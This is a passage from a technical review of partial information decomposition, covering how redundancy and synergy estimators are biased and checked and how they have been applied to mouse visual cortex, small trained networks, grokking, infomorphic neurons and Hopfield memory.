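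The bias can be large. For three unrelated ten-dimensional variables and 100 trials, the estimated joint information averages about 1.7 bits, and the estimate for each source is about 0.8 bits. MMI would split this bias roughly equally between redundancy and synergy. With 1,000 trials, the joint bias falls to 0.15 bits, but using 20 components per area instead of ten raises it to 0.6 bits.

The formula gives the bias of each mutual information but not of each atom, because there are again three equations and four unknowns. Venkatesh and colleagues assume that the union information has the same proportional bias as the joint information. If bias accounts for 20% of the joint information, they remove 20% of the union information, which also reduces the synergy by 20%. They then adjust any result that would make an atom negative.

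They offer no proof that the correction works, but they tested it on 100 random samples from each of several ten- and twenty-dimensional systems. The corrected atoms were mostly close to their true values, except in a system where both sources had only unique information. There the correction removed too much unique information and left too much redundancy and synergy. In the mouse data, image changes were much rarer than repeats, and their smaller sample could leave more false redundancy.

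### More redundancy when the image changes

Across about 40 mice, VISl and VISal had significantly more redundant information about primary visual cortex after an image change than after a repeat, and the redundancy lasted slightly longer. Both differences remained when Venkatesh and colleagues divided redundancy by the joint information. They found the same pattern with 20 components per area, and with the higher area VISam in place of VISal. In both analyses, redundancy was the largest atom. To rule out a sample-size effect, they randomly discarded repeats until both conditions had the same number of trials, and the difference persisted.

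They conclude that the visual cortex passes information on more robustly when that information matters for behaviour. The result is compatible with that, but the comparison doesn't separate relevance from novelty, because a changed image is also a new one. The repeats came at least four flashes into a run of the same image, by which time neurons commonly respond less.

Dividing by the joint information doesn't remove the effect of response strength either. In the earlier example with independent noise, redundancy is 55% of the joint information when both gains are 0.5, 63% when they are 1, and 78% when they are 3. A stronger response can therefore raise the redundant share even if the connections between areas stay the same.

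### Where Gaussian fits, exact activations and bins fail

A Gaussian model represents dependence only through covariances, so it misses XOR-like synergy. For example, two independent Gaussian sources can determine the sign of a Gaussian target that is positive when their signs match and negative otherwise, with a magnitude unrelated to either source. Every pair of variables is independent, so the covariances between them are zero and the fitted model gives an information estimate of zero, even though the sources together provide 1 bit of information about the target, all of it synergistic.

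Variability from trial to trial keeps information finite in a brain, but a deterministic artificial network gives the same activations whenever it receives the same input. If a continuous unit in such a network exactly copies a continuous target, it carries infinite information about that target.

When the target is discrete, the information is finite but often useless. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes and a unit takes a different value on every image. The unit's exact value identifies the image and therefore its class, so the unit carries all 3.32 bits of information about the label. The same is true of any other such unit, even in an untrained network, so two such units are completely redundant under every non-negative decomposition.

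Adding noise to the activations makes the measured information finite, but its value depends on the noise level. A copy of a Gaussian signal with standard deviation 1 carries 3.33 bits if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 6.64 bits if it has 0.01. The value also depends on the scale of the activations. If a unit's activations shrink tenfold while the noise stays at 0.1, the information falls from 3.33 bits to 0.5, even though the next layer could cancel the change by multiplying its weights by ten. A study of a deterministic network should therefore report how much noise was added relative to each unit's scale, and repeat the analysis at other noise levels.

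Rounding activations into bins raises the same question about bin width, and it soon requires more data than is available. Two bins for each of the thirty numbers in the mouse analysis already give more than a billion combinations. Wider bins lose information, while narrower ones make every trial unique again.

### Estimators without a Gaussian fit to the raw data

Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions*, extended $I_{sx}$ to continuous variables by replacing probabilities with densities $f$. For one observation, the redundancy is

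$$\log_2\frac{f(y,x_1)+f(y,x_2)}{f(y)\,[f(x_1)+f(x_2)]}$$

They estimate its average from distances between data points, in three steps:

1. For each point, find the smallest distance within which $k$ other points are close to it in the target and in at least one source.
2. Count the points within that distance in the target alone, $n_Y$, and the points within it in at least one source, $n_\vee$.
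3. Average over all $N$ points, where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large numbers:

$$\hat I_{sx}=\psi(k)+\psi(N)-\langle\psi(n_\vee)+\psi(n_Y)\rangle$$

This gives the redundancy in nats, and dividing by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits. The usual nearest-neighbour estimate of joint information differs mainly in that it requires points to be close in both sources. Ehrlich and colleagues recommend a $k$ of 2 to 4.

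The method assumes that the density changes little between neighbouring points and that distances in the two sources are comparable. Changing the units of one source can change the redundancy even with unlimited data, so the analyst has to standardise the sources or justify their scales. The continuous definition also behaves differently from the discrete one, which gave 0.415 bits of redundancy out of 2 for two coins. For two independent Gaussian sources and a target that copies both with noise of 0.01, the continuous definition gives 6.64 bits of redundancy, 6.64 bits of synergy and no unique information.

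Zhao and colleagues instead use normalizing flows, which are neural networks that can run backwards and so lose no information. They train one flow for each source and one for the target, so that each source–target pair becomes approximately Gaussian, and then apply the Gaussian algorithm to the outputs. They tested this on Gaussian data distorted with invertible functions. The table shows the result for sources with 100 and 60 dimensions and a two-dimensional target.

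| | $R$ | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 5.71 | 1.01 | 0 | 0.57 |
| With flows | 4.34 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gaussian fit to the distorted data | 1.48 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.13 |

The flows correctly identify which source has unique information, which the direct Gaussian fit does not, but they miss about a third of the total information and more than half of the synergy. These data were favourable because undoing the distortion would make them exactly Gaussian. Flows also fail on the example with matching signs. Every pair there is already Gaussian, so training has nothing to correct, and the covariances still show no information. In another test with discrete labels and 0.56 bits of pure synergy, the method found 0.30 bits of synergy and 0.12 bits of false redundancy.

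Other neural estimators estimate redundancy directly. *System Information Decomposition* (2023) proposes an invertible network that rearranges a variable's coordinates and then drops some of them to discard the information the variables don't share. This requires enough dimensions for the unshared information to fit into the dropped coordinates. The test case had 2 bits of redundancy, but the mutual information between every pair of variables was also 2 bits. An estimator of ordinary mutual information could have given the right number, so the result is weak evidence that the method isolates redundancy.

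*SΩI* (Bounoua, Franzese and Michiardi, 2024) estimates O-information for larger groups of variables without fitting a distribution. It adds noise of varying strength to the data and trains one network to recover the clean values from three kinds of input: all the noisy variables together, one noisy variable alone, or one noisy variable with clean copies of the others. The mean squared difference between the first and second reconstructions, weighted and summed over noise strengths, gives the total correlation. The same calculation for the first and third gives the dual total correlation. If the variables are independent, the others don't help the network recover any one of them, so all three reconstructions agree.

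This estimator worked well with 25,000 or more training samples, became more variable with 10,000 and was noticeably biased with 5,000. It was also biased on strongly synergistic systems after Bounoua and colleagues distorted their distributions to have long tails.

| Estimator | Main assumption | Largest test with a known answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian BROJA (Venkatesh and colleagues) | Gaussian data | 128 dimensions per variable | below $10^{-6}$, given the true covariances |
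| Nearest-neighbour $I_{sx}$ (Ehrlich and colleagues) | locally smooth density, comparable scales | two one-dimensional sources, two-dimensional target | shrinks with sample size, more slowly for the copy |
| Flows (Zhao and colleagues) | flows can make the data Gaussian | 100 and 60 dimensions, two-dimensional target | total 32% too low |
| Score-based O-information (Bounoua and colleagues) | continuous data, many samples | ten variables of 20 dimensions | small in plots, larger for strong synergy |

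### Checks to ask for

Shuffling the target across trials destroys any real information the sources carry about it, so any nonzero atoms that remain are estimation error. This is a useful minimum check, but it measures the error only where the true information is zero, and the bias can differ when the sources are informative.

A different shuffle reorders each neuron's responses separately among trials with the same stimulus, which preserves each neuron's information about the stimulus but removes the noise the neurons share. *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* (2026) compares shuffled and unshuffled responses using Fisher information, a measure of how finely a stimulus can be told apart from similar ones. In its model of 256 neurons, learning raised the shuffled information, which is the sum over single neurons, while the information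 in the whole population fell. This widening gap indicates more redundancy. The same shuffle can't test redundancy under BROJA, which depends only on the joint distribution of each source with the target. The shuffle preserves those distributions, so only the synergy would change.

To compare two conditions with different total information, a researcher also needs a null model that matches those totals. For each condition, the researcher can generate many random Gaussian systems with the same dimensions as the data, scale their gains until each has the joint information observed in that condition, and decompose them. If redundancy after image changes ranked higher among its matched systems than redundancy after repeats ranked among its own, stronger responses would be a less likely explanation for the difference. Equalizing trial numbers and dividing by the total information don't provide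 this comparison.

Plotting an estimate against the number of trials, $n$, shows whether it has converged. In the Gaussian case the bias is roughly proportional to $1/n$, so halving the number of trials about doubles it. If the estimate of an atom keeps shrinking as trials are added, part of it is still bias.

The conclusion should also hold under more than one definition. Rebbin and colleagues report that several measures correlate strongly on neural data, with $I_{sx}$ and Finn and Lizier's measure as exceptions. The O-information provides a check on the mouse recordings that doesn't depend on a definition, because for three variables it equals redundancy minus synergy whichever variable is the target. Bounoua and colleagues estimated it for the same three areas, without principal components or a Gaussian fit, and found higher values after image changes across 72 sessions. They found the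 same pattern with six areas. This makes it unlikely that the Gaussian model or BROJA produced the difference, although the same recordings can't show whether relevance, novelty or response strength caused it.

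## A handwritten-digit classifier: how representations change with depth and training

Researchers can record every unit in a small artificial network on every input, which avoids the noise and scarce trials of the mouse recordings. In *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) trained such a network to recognise handwritten digits and worked out how the neurons in each layer share information about which digit an image shows.

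The network classifies images from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images. It passes the 784 pixels of each image through seven layers. Three successive hidden layers, L3, L4 and L5, have only five neurons each, because using six neurons as sources would give more than 7.8 million atoms. The output layer has ten neurons, one per digit.

Each neuron can take only eight activation values, during both training and analysis. The next layer therefore receives only the rounded values, unlike when continuous activations are sorted into bins afterwards. Ehrlich and colleagues treat the training images as the whole population, so they can calculate the probabilities exactly. The results therefore describe how the network encodes those 60,000 images, which may differ from how it encodes handwriting in general.

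Over 20 runs, the networks classified 99.9% of the training images and 95% of the test images correctly. At 99.9% accuracy, each layer must carry at least 3.30 of the 3.32 bits in the label. The total therefore barely changes late in training, so changes in the atoms at that stage come almost entirely from changes in how the neurons divide up the information.

### Representational complexity

Ehrlich and colleagues ask how many neurons someone must read together to obtain an average piece of label information. For each atom, they take the size of the smallest group of sources that can supply it:

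$$m(\alpha)=\min_{A\in\alpha}|A|$$

The atom {1}{4}{23} has $m=1$, because source 1 is enough, and {12}{345} has $m=2$. Representational complexity is the average of $m$, weighted by the size of the atoms:

$$C=\frac{1}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)}\sum_\alpha m(\alpha)\,I_\partial(\alpha;Y)$$

If single neurons can supply everything, $C=1$. If every piece requires the whole layer, $C=n$.

With two sources, only the synergy requires both, so $C=1+S/I(X_1,X_2;Y)$. For the two-coin copy, $I_{sx}$ gives $C=1.21$. Ehrlich and colleagues get the same value when four labels are written in binary on four neurons, with each binary digit carried by two of the neurons. Giving each label its own neuron (one-hot coding) lowers $C$ to 1. Writing sixteen labels in binary on four neurons gives $C=1.67$.

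These values depend on the redundancy function. For the two coins, BROJA gives $C=1$ and MMI gives 1.5. For the sixteen labels, MMI gives 2.5.

Under $I_{sx}$, which Ehrlich and colleagues use, $C$ also depends on the number of activation levels. The XOR of two binary neurons has $C=1.42$. If the neurons have eight levels and the target is the XOR of whether each exceeds a threshold, $C$ rises to 1.89. Every decomposition without negative atoms gives 2 in both cases. Values of $C$ are therefore most comparable between layers with the same number of neurons and levels.

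### Complexity falls with training and depth

In the digit network, $C$ fell during training and from each five-neuron layer to the next, ending close to 1. The hidden layers may have been adopting the format of the one-hot output, which has a complexity of exactly 1, but this can't fully explain the decline. When Ehrlich and colleagues trained networks to output the digit as a four-bit binary number, a code with $C=1.46$, complexity in the hidden layers rose briefly after about ten epochs (passes through the training images), then fell below 1.46.

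They found a similar decline in a larger convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They analysed its last two hidden layers, which again had five neurons each, and $C$ was lower in the later one. The network classified 99.9% of its training images correctly but only 69% of the test images, so low complexity on the training set doesn't guarantee good generalisation.

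Another experiment used randomly reassigned labels, which a network can only memorise. Complexity peaked around epoch 200, then fell on the training images but stayed high on the test images. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest that this gap could help researchers study overfitting.

The test result may be a sampling artefact, though. Random test labels have no relation to the images, so the true information is zero and $C$ is undefined. In 60,000 test images, chance would produce about 0.001 bits of apparent information in one eight-level neuron, but about 0.1 bits in a layer that uses a thousand activation patterns. Almost all of this false information would look synergistic.

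The ordering by depth also depends on the measure. Ehrlich and colleagues compared $C$ with an entropy-based measure that Reing and colleagues proposed in 2021. Reing's measure fell only in the first epochs and did not decrease from layer to layer. It averages over all groups of neurons of a given size, which amounts to reading the neurons in random order. If one neuron out of five copies the target and the rest are irrelevant, $C$ is 1 but Reing's measure is 3, the average number of neurons someone would have to read to find the right one. Local intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many coordinates are needed to describe the activation patterns and ignores the label, also fell with training but showed no consistent ordering by depth.

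For wider layers, Ehrlich and colleagues combine neurons into groups and treat each group as one source. With $d$ neurons per group, the true complexity lies between the grouped value and $d$ times that value. These bounds are useful for ten neurons in five pairs, but for a thousand neurons in five groups, the upper bound is 200 times the lower one. Sampling five neurons instead gives no bound, because it misses larger interactions and can count information as synergistic when a neuron outside the sample carries it alone.

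### Redundancy, vulnerability and dropout

A complexity of 1 may mean that only one neuron holds each piece of information, or that several neurons hold copies of it. To distinguish these cases, Gutknecht and colleagues calculated the average degrees of redundancy and vulnerability, $\bar r$ and $\bar v$, in the same three layers. $\bar r$ is the average number of single neurons that can each supply a piece of information, and $\bar v$ is the average number that are each necessary to obtain it. The analysis covers ten runs and reuses networks that Ehrlich and colleagues had trained, so it isn't an independent replication.

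Redundancy rose sharply in all three layers during the first epoch. It then settled at a lower level in L3, while in L4 and L5 it dipped and rose again. By the end of training, L3 had lower redundancy than either deeper layer in every run, but the order of L4 and L5 varied. Vulnerability fell during training in every layer and every run but remained highest in L3. More individual neurons therefore came to provide label information, and that information depended less on any particular neuron.

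Networks with six and ten activation levels showed the same main trends. Their absolute values are harder to compare because the number of levels limits how much information a neuron can hold, which is at most 2.58 bits for six levels. If a layer of five neurons holds the whole label, $\bar r$ cannot exceed 3.9 with six levels, 4.5 with eight, or 5 with ten.

Gutknecht and colleagues also trained networks with dropout, which silences randomly chosen neurons during training. For each image, they silenced one of the five neurons in a chosen layer. This reduced the layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold and left test accuracy almost unchanged, but redundancy increased only moderately, and only in L3. Like an error-correcting code, a layer can withstand the loss of any one neuron without keeping copies of the information that neuron carries.

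In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) reported a clearer increase in redundancy. They trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons either to copy one of two input bits or to compute their XOR. Stronger dropout, up to a probability of 0.5 per neuron, made the hidden layers more redundant on both tasks.

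The two studies measure different things. Proca and colleagues use the next layer as the target, average over pairs of neurons and report redundancy as a share of each pair's joint information. Their main measure is MMI, so redundancy can rise merely because dropout makes the neurons more equally informative. Both studies support the claim that dropout makes a network depend less on single neurons, but the evidence that it does this by creating copies is weaker.

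### An autoencoder with up to 2,048 sources

Because $\bar r$ and $\bar v$ need so few terms, Gutknecht and colleagues could also analyse a convolutional autoencoder, which compresses an image through a narrow layer called the bottleneck and then reconstructs it. They trained it on 100,000 face images and used the input image as the target. The largest layers had 2,048 sources.

With a bottleneck of 128 neurons, redundancy rose within the first epoch in every layer except the first, then stayed mostly constant. Layers after the bottleneck had more redundancy than layers of the same size before it. Vulnerability stayed at zero throughout training, within numerical error. Among bottlenecks of 12 to 20 neurons, the wider ones ended training with higher redundancy and lower vulnerability.

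The choice of target makes some of these results almost inevitable. Each of the 100,000 images is a separate target value, so identifying one takes 16.6 bits. Even before training, 2,000 neurons can easily give every image its own activation pattern, and the patterns will almost always remain distinct if one neuron is removed. Vulnerability near zero is therefore weak evidence of what the network has learned.

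The effect of bottleneck width is also partly arithmetic. Each eight-level neuron holds at most 3 bits, so if the bottleneck distinguishes all the images, $\bar r$ cannot exceed 2.2 with 12 neurons or 3.6 with 20.

The difference between layers of equal size is more informative, since these limits are the same for both. Gutknecht and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck discards some information, so the later layers have less to represent and can represent it more redundantly. Since $\bar r$ is a ratio, it could also rise because single neurons become more informative. Reporting the numerator and the joint information separately would show which happened.

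### Specialisation in pairs of neurons

In 2017, Tax, Mediano and Shanahan applied $I_{\min}$ to pairs of hidden neurons in restricted Boltzmann machines, which are generative networks that learn the statistics of their training data. They found a short phase in which the neurons learned redundant information about the target, followed by a longer one in which unique information grew. They interpreted the later phase as specialisation.

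Gutknecht and colleagues point out that this can occur together with the growing redundancy in the digit classifier, although the two seem to conflict. Suppose five neurons respond only to the digit 3 and five others only to the digit 7. In 25 of the 45 possible pairs, the neurons come from different groups, and each has 0.317 bits of unique information under $I_{\min}$. But each neuron also has four copies in the layer, so $\bar r$ is 5.1 and $\bar v$ is zero. An analysis of pairs can therefore show that neurons specialise without showing whether the layer depends on any one of them.

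An analysis of pairs also misses information available only from three or more neurons together. Ehrlich and colleagues found that complexity was highest early in training, when this omission would matter most.

### Synergy in networks that learn several tasks

Proca and colleagues asked whether learning several tasks makes a network more synergistic. In one experiment, agents in a simulated 3D environment had to find a reward by computing the XOR of cues on the surrounding barriers. Synergy rose when the agents moved from a two-cue task to a three-cue task, although they never fully mastered the three-cue task. It did not rise when the new tasks differed only in having the reward further away.

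In another experiment, recurrent networks learned two tasks that each required picking the stronger of two stimuli. The tasks used either the same group of inputs or different groups. Proca and colleagues call these groups modalities. For tasks in different modalities, mixing the training examples gave higher accuracy and more synergy than training on one task after the other, which caused some forgetting. For tasks in the same modality, the order made no significant difference. Mixed training also produced more synergy when the tasks used different modalities than when they shared one. Every network learned two tasks, so the number of tasks alone can't explain these results.

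Proca and colleagues conclude that synergy supports the integration of information from several sources. But because of how they define redundancy, the synergy they measure in networks that handle two modalities may just reflect neurons that carry more varied information. If two neurons pass different features to the next layer, the system resembles the two-coin copy, where MMI assigns half the information to synergy and BROJA assigns none. They report consistent results with $I_{\min}$, but it treats the two-coin copy the same way as MMI, so the agreement doesn't rule out this explanation. Repeating the analysis with BROJA would be a better test.

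### Grokking

Some networks memorise their training examples and only much later, sometimes suddenly, begin to answer new ones correctly. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) looked for signs of it in the O-information of a network learning addition modulo 97. They trained the network, which had one hidden layer of 250 neurons, on 40% of the data, with five random starts per setting.

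Clauw and colleagues grouped the neurons into ten clusters and calculated the O-information of every combination of clusters. They took the lowest value as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy, then rescaled both to run from 0 to 1. With weak weight decay, a penalty on large weights, they describe five phases:

1. Redundancy is high and synergy low.
2. Synergy rises as redundancy falls, and the test loss peaks.
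3. Both fall.
4. Both rise quickly.
5. Synergy falls, redundancy rises and test accuracy improves.

Stronger weight decay removed phases 3 and 4 and shortened the delay before generalisation. With very strong weight decay, the network never generalised and its synergy was lower. Clauw and colleagues suggest an early synergy peak could predict grokking, but they tested only a few settings and say the idea needs statistical tests.

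They also trained the most synergistic clusters alone, with all other neurons set to zero. With stronger weight decay, these subnetworks generalised in fewer epochs than the full network. But the remaining neurons did not perform very differently when trained alone, so the evidence that synergy causes generalisation is weak.

The analysis also has no target, so some of the measured synergy may have nothing to do with the sum. Clauw and colleagues use a Gaussian copula, which reshapes each variable's distribution and then fits a Gaussian model, so it can miss XOR-like dependence. Rescaling also hides whether a peak is large in bits. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) still treat a shift from redundancy to synergy during grokking as a conjecture with partial support.

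### Which patterns recur

| Study | Sources | Target | Measure | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich and colleagues | five neurons | digit label | $C$ with $I_{sx}$ | complexity falls |
| Gutknecht and colleagues | five neurons | digit label | $\bar r$ and $\bar v$ | redundancy rises, vulnerability falls |
| Tax and colleagues | pairs of neurons | label | $I_{\min}$ | redundancy first, then unique information |
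| Proca and colleagues | pairs of neurons | next layer | MMI and $I_{\min}$ | synergy rises when tasks combine more inputs |
| Clauw and colleagues | clusters of neurons | none | O-information | synergy peaks, then redundancy rises |

Redundancy is high or rising early in training in the digit classifier, the Boltzmann machines and the grokking network. The digit classifier and the grokking network also become more redundant late in training. Riedl and Rosas propose that increasingly capable systems tend to move from redundancy towards synergy when resources are limited. The digit classifier is a counterexample within a single training run. Its layers are severely limited, with only five neurons each, yet label information becomes easier to read from single neurons as performance improves. Proca and colleagues report results that fit the proposal better, but they use the next layer as the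 target instead of the label. A layer can make the label easier to read while passing on a varied mixture of other features.

The activation function may also matter. The digit classifier uses tanh, which pushes large inputs towards −1 or 1, and Gutknecht and colleagues report that most of its units are close to these limits. If every unit took only the two extreme values, $\bar r$ could not exceed 1.5 for a layer that holds the whole label. Proca and colleagues chose ReLU units, which have no upper limit, because functions that saturate at both ends can compress information by themselves. Nobody has varied the activation function and the target separately in the same network.

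These networks are tiny by current standards. The main results for the digit classifier come from 15 neurons, and Proca and colleagues' layers have ten neurons each. Layers in large language models have thousands of units, which leaves more room for copies of the same information and allows many more combinations of units, so the balance between redundancy and synergy could be quite different.

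## Neurons trained on an information goal of their own

Backpropagation, the standard way to train networks like the digit classifier, measures the error at the output and passes corrections back through every layer. The atoms are a by-product that researchers measure after training. An infomorphic neuron instead adjusts its weights to raise or lower the atoms directly, using only the signals that reach it.

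The sources and target also differ from those in the digit classifier, where the neurons were the sources and the label was the target. For an infomorphic neuron, the target is its own output, and the sources are the different kinds of input it receives, which may include the label.

### Older goals rewritten as atoms

Similar circuits recur across the cortex in areas that do very different jobs, so neuroscientists have looked for a general objective that doesn't mention vision, movement or memory. Wibral, Priesemann and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach*, wrote several such objectives as weighted sums of atoms. If a neuron has a driving, or feedforward, input $F$ and a contextual input $C$, the entropy of its output $Y$ has five parts:

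$$H(Y)=U_F+U_C+R+S+H(Y|F,C)$$

The last part is randomness that neither input explains. An objective $G$ gives each part a weight, positive if learning should increase it and negative if learning should reduce it:

$$G=\gamma_F U_F+\gamma_C U_C+\gamma_R R+\gamma_S S+\gamma_H H(Y|F,C)$$

| Objective | $U_F$ | $U_C$ | $R$ | $S$ | $H(Y\mid F,C)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infomax | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
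| Coherent infomax ($0\le\phi<1$) | $\phi$ | 0 | 1 | $\phi-1$ | 0 |
| Predictive coding | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Coding with synergy | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Infomax maximises the output's information about the driving input, whether or not the context also provides it. Kay and Phillips's coherent infomax favours driving information that the context supports. They built it on interaction information, $R-S$, so it penalises synergy as a side effect. For predictive coding, Wibral and colleagues designed a small circuit in which one unit fires when a prediction is wrong, and the objective is to minimise that unit's entropy. This objective would be useless in most other circuits, because a neuron could meet it by never firing. They also proposed a goal of their own, coding with synergy, for cases where the context helps to decode the input, as a key decodes a message.

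Shannon's quantities can express only some of these objectives. The three equations for two sources imply that, in any weighted sum of mutual informations, the weights on $R$ and $S$ must have the same sum as the weights on $U_F$ and $U_C$. The first three rows of the table satisfy this condition, but coding with synergy and objectives that reward redundancy alone do not.

### From inputs to a weight change

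Wibral and colleagues specified objectives but no general learning rule. Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2023), in *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning*, derived one for a neuron with two classes of input. Learning takes five steps:

1. The neuron adds up its feedforward inputs with one set of weights and its contextual inputs with another, which gives two numbers, $F$ and $C$.
2. An activation function combines them into a firing probability, and the neuron randomly outputs +1 or −1 with that probability.
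3. After a batch of examples, the algorithm sorts $F$ and $C$ into bins, counts how often each pair occurs, and combines the counts with the firing probabilities to get the joint distribution of $F$, $C$ and $Y$.
4. It calculates the redundancy from this distribution and gets the other atoms by subtraction.
5. It calculates how a small change in each weight would change $G$, and moves the weights in the direction that increases $G$.

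In their classification experiment, the activation function was

$$A(F,C)=F\,[0.5+\sigma(2FC)]$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The context can multiply $F$ by anything from 0.5 to 1.5, but it can't reverse its sign. If $C$ is zero, the multiplier is exactly 1, so the neuron still works when the context is missing.

The last step requires a redundancy function with a usable gradient. Makkeh and colleagues chose $I_{sx}$ because it is a smooth function of the probabilities. The gradient of MMI depends only on the weaker source and jumps when the other source becomes the weaker one. BROJA would require a separate optimisation for every neuron after every batch.

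### Rewarding redundancy between an image and its label

Makkeh and colleagues first trained ten neurons on MNIST, one for each digit. The neuron for the digit 3 receives the whole image as its feedforward input, and its context is +1 if the label is 3 and −1 otherwise. If its output followed the thickness of the pen strokes, the information would be unique to the image. If it copied the label regardless of the image, the information would be unique to the label, and the neuron would be useless on unlabelled images. If it fired only when the image sum and the label disagreed, most of the information would be synergistic.

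Redundancy is high when either the image sum or the label alone is enough to predict the neuron's output. This requires the image sum to separate 3s from other digits, so rewarding redundancy turns the neuron into a detector for 3. A perfect detector would have about 0.47 bits of redundancy, the entropy of a yes/no label that is "yes" one time in ten.

The objective gave redundancy a weight of 1 and the other three atoms 0.1 each, which kept neurons from settling on a constant output. The network classified 89.7% of test images correctly, compared with 91.9% for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Once the label is removed, each neuron computes the same function as logistic regression, so the network could not have outperformed it. The experiment therefore shows only that a local objective can come close to a known solution.

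The same kind of neuron behaves differently with other weights in its objective. In a second experiment, eight neurons received images of eight horizontal bars, each present half the time. Each neuron's context was the output of the other seven, and its objective rewarded only the unique information from the image. Almost every neuron learned a different bar. In the rare failures, two neurons learned the same bar, and both then had low unique information and high redundancy.

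### Adding the neighbouring neurons as a third input

A neuron in a hidden layer needs context from both the label and the other neurons in its layer. If every neuron maximises redundancy between the image and the label, the neurons tend to learn the same thing, but a neuron trained only to differ from its neighbours may learn something irrelevant to the label. *What should a neuron aim for?* (Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a third class of input, the lateral input $L$, which comes from other neurons in the same layer. The output entropy then has 18 atoms plus the unexplained part, so the objective has 19 weights.

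One objective, chosen by reasoning, rewards only the atom {F}{C}, the information that the image and the label each provide but the neighbouring neurons don't. A network with 100 hidden neurons trained on this objective reached 92.8% accuracy on MNIST.

Schneider and colleagues also searched for better values of the objective's weights. In six searches of 1,000 trials each, they trained networks and kept the objectives with the highest accuracy on validation images, which were held back from training. The best objective raised test accuracy to 94.9%, matching a network of the same size trained with backpropagation. With 2,000 hidden neurons, the infomorphic network reached 97.5%, against 98.0% for backpropagation, but only after they limited each neuron to 100 lateral connections. With all the lateral connections in place, accuracy declined beyond 500 neurons because the weights stopped converging.

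On CIFAR-10, with 100 hidden neurons, a new search for the objective's weights gave 42.5% accuracy, against 42.2% for backpropagation. The weights found on MNIST still gave 41.1%, so the objective transferred fairly well. These scores are low for CIFAR-10, well below the 69% of Ehrlich and colleagues' convolutional network.

To find out which atoms mattered, Schneider and colleagues set each weight to zero in turn and retrained the network. Four weights turned out to be critical on MNIST:

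| Atom | Weight | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| {F}{C} | 0.98 | favours label information that the neighbours lack |
| {F}{L} | −0.99 | discourages copying neighbours on matters unrelated to the label |
| {F}{C}{L} | 0.33 | tolerates some copying of label information |
| {FC}{FL} | −0.97 | discourages information that requires the image together with the label or the neighbours |

The search confirmed the atom that had been chosen by reasoning and added three others. Whether copying a neighbour is harmful or mildly useful depends on whether the copied information concerns the label, and an objective with only two input classes cannot distinguish these cases. On CIFAR-10, the two most important atoms were {F}{C}{L} and {F}{C}, which suggests that overlap between neurons matters more there.

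### Storing patterns in a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network stores patterns of +1s and −1s in the connections among its neurons. At each step, every neuron adds up the weighted outputs of the others and takes the sign of the sum. A stored pattern stays the same under this update, and ideally the network also recovers it from a corrupted copy. The classical Hebbian rule strengthens the connection between two neurons for each pattern in which their values match and weakens it for each one in which they differ. A network trained this way can store about 0.14 patterns per neuron.

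Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2025) measured the atoms in a Hebbian network of 500 neurons in *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*. The sources were a neuron's recurrent input and its correct value in the stored pattern (the teaching signal). Redundancy was high up to the capacity limit and fell beyond it, and four other PID measures gave the same result. High redundancy here is close to a restatement of successful recall. If the recurrent input always produces the correct value, then the input's sign, the teaching signal and the output are all the same bit, and that bit is redundant.

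The neurons were then trained with redundancy as the objective. During training, the teaching signal shifts the recurrent sum up or down by 2.3, and a sigmoid turns the total into a firing probability. With no recurrent input, the output is correct 91% of the time and carries 0.56 bits about the teaching signal. If the recurrent input adds another 2.3 in the correct direction, these rise to 99% and 0.92 bits. Learning therefore pushes the recurrent input in the correct direction, so that it can produce the pattern alone once the teaching signal is gone.

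| Learning rule or objective | Patterns stored per neuron |
|---|---|
| Hebbian rule | 0.14 |
| Earlier infomorphic network (Makkeh and colleagues) | 0.35 |
| Interaction information, $R-S$ | none |
| Information between output and recurrent input | none |
| Joint information | 0.85 |
| Redundancy | 1.59 |
| Information between output and teaching signal | 1.62 |
| Best weights found by search | 1.70 |
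| Theoretical limit | 2 |

Networks trained for redundancy stored more than ten times as many patterns as networks using the Hebbian rule, and more than networks using two other modern learning rules. Much of the improvement came from the training procedure, since the earlier infomorphic network had almost the same objective but stored only 0.35 patterns per neuron. Blümel and colleagues tested their changes one at a time and found that the most effective were removing randomness from recall, fixing the strength of the teaching signal and using a better optimiser.

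The capacity test is also lenient, because it starts the network in a stored pattern and only checks whether the network stays there. Above about 0.8 patterns per neuron, this network and those trained with the other rules could repair almost no corruption. The useful capacity for completing partial patterns, which is the usual purpose of such a memory, is therefore at most about half the reported capacity.

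Using ordinary mutual information as the objective gives 1.62, so PID may not be necessary for this result. Blümel and colleagues argue, however, that this objective works by raising redundancy indirectly. Their evidence is that beyond capacity, mutual information stays high while redundancy and recall fall together.

However, $I_{sx}$ makes the two objectives similar. Suppose a neuron copies the teaching signal and its recurrent input is unrelated noise, spread evenly over the 60 bins used in the study. MMI and BROJA give zero redundancy, but $I_{sx}$ gives 0.976 bits out of 1. This is because any particular bin is rare, so the statement "the recurrent input is in this bin or the teaching signal has this value" is nearly as informative as the teaching signal alone. Real recurrent inputs are less evenly spread, so the two quantities can diverge. Still, the study is better evidence for aligning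 the output with the teaching signal than for redundancy as a separate principle. Training with a measure that gives zero redundancy when the recurrent input is unrelated noise would be a stronger test.

### What changing the objective can establish

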